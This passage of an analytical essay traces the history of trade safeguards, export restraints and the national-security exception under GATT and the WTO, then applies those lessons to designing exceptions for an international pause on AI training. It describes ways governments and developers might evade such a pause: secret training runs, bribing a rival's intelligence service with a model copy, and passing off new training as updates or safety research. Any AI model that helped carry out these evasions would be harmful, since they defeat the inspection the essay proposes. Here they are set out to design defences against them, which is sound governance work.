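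Governments also wrote safeguards that formally applied to every country but mainly affected a few. Finland put a surcharge on tights below a certain price, and Canada exempted more expensive leather shoes from its restrictions. Singapore objected that the Finnish measure was aimed at low-cost suppliers in developing countries. According to the GATT note, some governments also exempted their free-trade partners, as Australia did for New Zealand when it restricted chest freezer imports in 1976.

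In the Tokyo Round, the European Community wanted the right to impose safeguards selectively and have a committee review the decision afterwards. Others wanted the exporting country or the committee to agree beforehand. Developing countries were divided at first, because some small exporters hoped that selective safeguards would hit only their larger competitors. Those exporters changed their minds when they saw how selectivity worked in textiles, where the Community was demanding restraints even from countries with tiny shares of its market. The round ended without an agreement on safeguards.

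Textiles were the one industry in which governments had openly accepted selective safeguards. A one-year arrangement for cotton in 1961 led to a longer one, and then to the Multi-Fibre Arrangement of 1974, which added wool and synthetic fibres. By the early 1990s it restricted exports from nearly 40 developing and formerly communist countries. Requiring safeguards to apply to all exporting countries encouraged secret or informal deals, but allowing selective ones in textiles produced open discrimination that lasted more than thirty years and kept spreading.

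The dispute continued after the Tokyo Round. A participant at a 1982 trade conference in Washington, quoted by Bown and McCulloch (2003), said that no subject there caused a more heated debate.

### What the 1994 agreement changed

The Uruguay Round finally produced an Agreement on Safeguards, which took effect when the WTO was founded in 1995. It was meant to make the official exception easier to use and to ban the unofficial one.

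- **Export restraints.** Governments may not seek, take or maintain them. They had four years to end existing ones, and each importer could keep one until the end of 1999. The European Community used this for Japanese cars.
- **Time limits.** A safeguard may last four years, or eight if the government shows that it is still needed and that the industry is adjusting. Developing countries get ten. The government must then leave the product alone for as long as the safeguard lasted, and for at least two years.
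- **Retaliation.** Exporters can't retaliate during the first three years if the safeguard meets the legal conditions and follows an absolute rise in imports.
- **Selectivity.** A safeguard must apply to imports from everywhere. But a government using quotas may cut one exporter's share more than the others' if that country's sales have grown disproportionately.

The European Community consented only in return for the last rule. UNCTAD doubted whether the rule was "anything other than selectivity in disguise", although it applies only where injury has already happened and for no more than four years.

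UNCTAD also worried that export restraints would continue secretly as arrangements between companies. The agreement forbids governments to encourage such arrangements but doesn't require governments to prevent them. UNCTAD's fear seems to have been mostly wrong, at least at first. Hoekman and Mavroidis (2023), in *Reassessing the Safeguards Mess*, credit the agreement with outlawing voluntary export restraints. But they argue that later court rulings on safeguards pushed governments towards more discriminatory measures, including managed trade by the United States.

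### A legal test that nobody could pass

Those rulings concerned what a government must prove. Under the 1994 agreement, it must show that increased imports caused the injury, and it may not blame imports for harm from other causes. Sykes argues that proving this is logically impossible, because the quantity of imports results from supply and demand and doesn't cause anything by itself.

Suppose people in country A buy 100 tonnes of steel a year, 70 from domestic steelmakers and 30 from abroad. The domestic steelmakers' wages then rise, so they cut production to 60 tonnes, and buyers import 40. Higher wages caused both changes, but an official comparing the import and production figures would conclude that imports had injured the industry.

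The Appellate Body faced this problem in a case about American restrictions on lamb imports. It faulted the United States for not separating the harm done by imports from the harm done by a cut in subsidies to American farmers. But as Goldstein and Sykes point out, the subsidy cut would have made American lamb more expensive and so increased imports. Because the increase in imports would have been partly a result of the cut, the United States could not have separated the two harms.

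Economists have suggested coherent tests. In a 1984 copper case, Pindyck and Rotemberg estimated what would have happened if a quota had held imports at their earlier level. They found that recession and labour costs had done more harm than the rise in imports. The American trade commission unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. Even a coherent test can produce disagreement, but at least the disagreement is about facts.

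The Appellate Body also revived the requirement that safeguards respond to unforeseen developments, which governments had ignored for decades and left out of the 1994 agreement. By the end of 2003 it had ruled against every safeguard it reviewed, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Murk at the WTO*. People who regard safeguards as wasteful protectionism might welcome these rulings. Sykes took no position on whether safeguards are good for the world, but warned that governments denied a lawful way to protect an industry might protect it in a worse way.

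### The American steel tariffs of 2002

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30% on most major steel products, to last three years. He exempted Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan, which had free-trade agreements with the United States, and most developing countries that sold it little steel. His officials later excluded hundreds of individual products. *How Different Are Safeguards from Antidumping?* (Bown, 2013) uses the case to study how such unequal treatment affected trade. Bown notes that economists who accept some protection as inevitable often prefer safeguards because they are supposed to treat all exporters alike.

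The European Union and seven other WTO members challenged the tariffs. The Appellate Body ruled against the United States in November 2003, partly because of the exemptions. American officials had counted steel imports from every country when they assessed the injury, then exempted several of those countries from the tariffs. They hadn't shown that the imports they did tax were enough to cause serious injury on their own.

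The three-year delay on retaliation applies only to lawful safeguards, so the ruling ended it. The European Union had prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state Bush needed in the next year's election. He withdrew the steel tariffs on December 4, less than a month after the ruling.

Retaliation was probably a major reason the tariffs ended, though Bush said they had served their purpose, and American companies that used steel had been complaining about the cost. Even so, the tariffs had been in place for about twenty months, and nobody had to compensate the exporters for that period.

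### The national-security exception

GATT's Article XXI lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". Unlike a safeguard, a security measure has no time limit, requires no compensation and can single out one country.

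The United States has long argued that the exception is *self-judging*, meaning that only the government using it can decide whether it applies. A WTO panel rejected this argument in 2019, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia. After conflict between the two countries began in 2014, Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Like the United States, Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its decision.

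The panel ruled that a government can largely decide for itself what its security requires, as long as it acts in good faith and the measure has some plausible connection to an emergency. But whether the emergency exists is a matter of fact, which a panel can check. The panel found that there had been one since 2014, and Russia won. A government could therefore pass this test, which made it quite different from the test for safeguards.

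In 2018 President Trump used a 1962 security law to put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, mostly from allies. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against the United States because the tariffs didn't respond to a war or other emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed, but it had already blocked so many appointments to the Appellate Body that nobody was left to hear the appeal. Goldstein and Sykes still listed the case as under appeal in September 2025.

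The metal tariffs also brought back export restraints. South Korea, Brazil and Argentina accepted quotas on their steel to escape the tariff, a kind of bargain the 1994 agreement had forbidden for safeguards. The European Union and China called the tariffs safeguards in disguise and retaliated at once. In 2023 a panel ruled against China's retaliation, finding that the safeguard rules didn't apply to a measure the United States had taken on security grounds. A government could therefore avoid the limits on one exception by invoking another.

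In 2025 Trump raised the metal tariffs to 50% for most countries and used the same law to impose tariffs on cars, lorries, copper and timber. The Supreme Court struck down his country-by-country tariffs in February 2026, but those were based on a different law, so the security tariffs stayed in force.

Goldstein and Sykes think the WTO helped bring this about by being "too legalistic and inflexible". They argue that the old GATT lasted because it tolerated export restraints and let governments block cases they weren't willing to lose. When judges took away those options, the United States stopped following the rules. UNCTAD had taken the opposite view in 1994, naming the spread of informal restraints as a major cause of GATT's lost credibility.

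I think both views have some merit, but the argument for flexibility explains less than it seems to. Goldstein and Sykes concede that temporary safeguards would have done little against China's long-term industrial policy, which was the main American grievance. So an easier safeguard clause might not have kept the United States inside the rules. A pause also leaves less room for tolerated breaches than a tariff agreement does, because one forbidden training run can matter more than years of steel quotas.

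### Tolerated breaches of a pause

Equal treatment meant that a country using a trade safeguard had to restrict imports from all other countries. An exemption from a pause frees the country that uses it from a restriction, so equal treatment would mean letting the others use it too. In both cases, the equal rule gives governments more to lose from an official exception, and so a reason to make a private deal instead.

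In a pause, the equivalent of an export restraint would probably be a breach that another government agrees to ignore. Suppose government A wants to do a forbidden training run but knows that government C could claim any exemption A received, so A does the run in secret. Government B's intelligence service finds out, and A offers B a copy of the model in return for silence. Like an export restraint, this deal benefits the two governments that make it and harms a third.

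The semiconductor case suggests that part of the remedy is to let any member challenge an arrangement between two others, however informal. A member can't challenge an arrangement it doesn't know about, so inspectors would have to report to every member at once. The treaty could also make it a breach to conceal another member's breach.

### Four exceptions a pause might need

The table applies the trade record to four likely exceptions.

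| Exception | Who decides | What the applicant must show | How long it lasts | Does it extend to all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Inspectors, from a register | The model is unchanged since the cut-off date | Until the pause ends | Yes, but it helps the leader most |
| Safety research | An independent technical panel, before training | Existing models can't answer the question, and inspectors can watch the run | One run with a fixed number of operations | Yes, on the same conditions, with the safety findings shared |
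| Emergencies | Inspectors at once, then the council within days | An event that outsiders can confirm | 30 days, then a compulsory gap | Yes, for any member in a similar emergency |
| Defence | No one can grant it for training | Not applicable | Not applicable | The ban applies to all |

All four depend on a decision before the exception is used, or within days of its use. A WTO court could rule against the steel tariffs after twenty months and still do some good, because a tariff stops hurting exporters when it ends. A developer could finish a forbidden training run in about a month and would still have the model after any ruling.

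Even an exception that only lets people keep using existing models could be abused. A developer could keep training an old model and call the result an update, widening the exception much as a one-year arrangement for cotton grew to cover most textiles. Inspectors could prevent this by recording a digital fingerprint of each model on the cut-off date and treating any change as new training. Developers would need a small allowance for repairs, such as fixing a security flaw, and MIRI's limit on further training could cap it.

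Developers could use an exception for safety research the way governments have used antidumping law, as an easier route to the same result. They can describe many training runs as safety research, because studying a dangerous ability sometimes requires a model that has it. A panel should ask for facts it can check, such as the size of the run, the data and who will have access to the model. If it demanded proof that the new model would be safe, it would repeat the Appellate Body's mistake, because nobody can supply that proof before training. Developers would gain less from a false description if they had to share their safety findings and keep the model under inspectors' control.

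Equal access creates a difficulty, because several similar runs are more dangerous than one. If two members want to study the same question, the panel could require them to do a single run together. That would still treat them equally, though rivals may not want to work in the same laboratory.

**Emergencies.** Article XIX lets a government act before consulting anyone in "critical circumstances", and governments did so in a large number of cases. The designers of a pause should therefore expect members to use any urgent procedure routinely. This is another reason to limit the emergency clause to running existing models on reserve chips, the use that would do the least harm if abused. The required gap between uses could be modeled on the 1994 agreement, with a minimum of perhaps six months so that a member couldn't declare one short emergency after another.

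Equal treatment would work differently here than for research. If hackers attack only A's hospitals, B doesn't need extra chips and shouldn't get them. If hackers attack B's hospitals next year, B should get extra chips on the same terms as A.

A self-judging exception for military AI training runs would probably undo the pause, because each government could exempt the work its rivals fear most. The Russian ruling offers a compromise in which a panel checks whether an emergency exists and the government decides what measures it needs. That might be tolerable for a trade restriction, but in a war scare between two AI powers, both would face a real emergency and could lawfully resume training.

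Inspectors also couldn't easily check a claim of military need, since a government would have to reveal its plans to prove it. The safest rule is to let armed forces use existing models but forbid military training above the cap, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty ideally would. Some countries might refuse to sign a treaty with this rule. The United States has refused to let WTO judges review its security claims about steel, so it seems unlikely to let foreign inspectors review its security claims about AI.

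If the major powers insisted on a defence exception, negotiators could give every member the same fixed amount of computing power for military training and have inspectors check only how much each member used. Members would gain nothing by lying about its purpose, because they wouldn't have to prove one. But since members could use the allowance for anything, it would in effect raise the cap, and negotiators should judge it by how dangerous a model trained with that much computing power could be.
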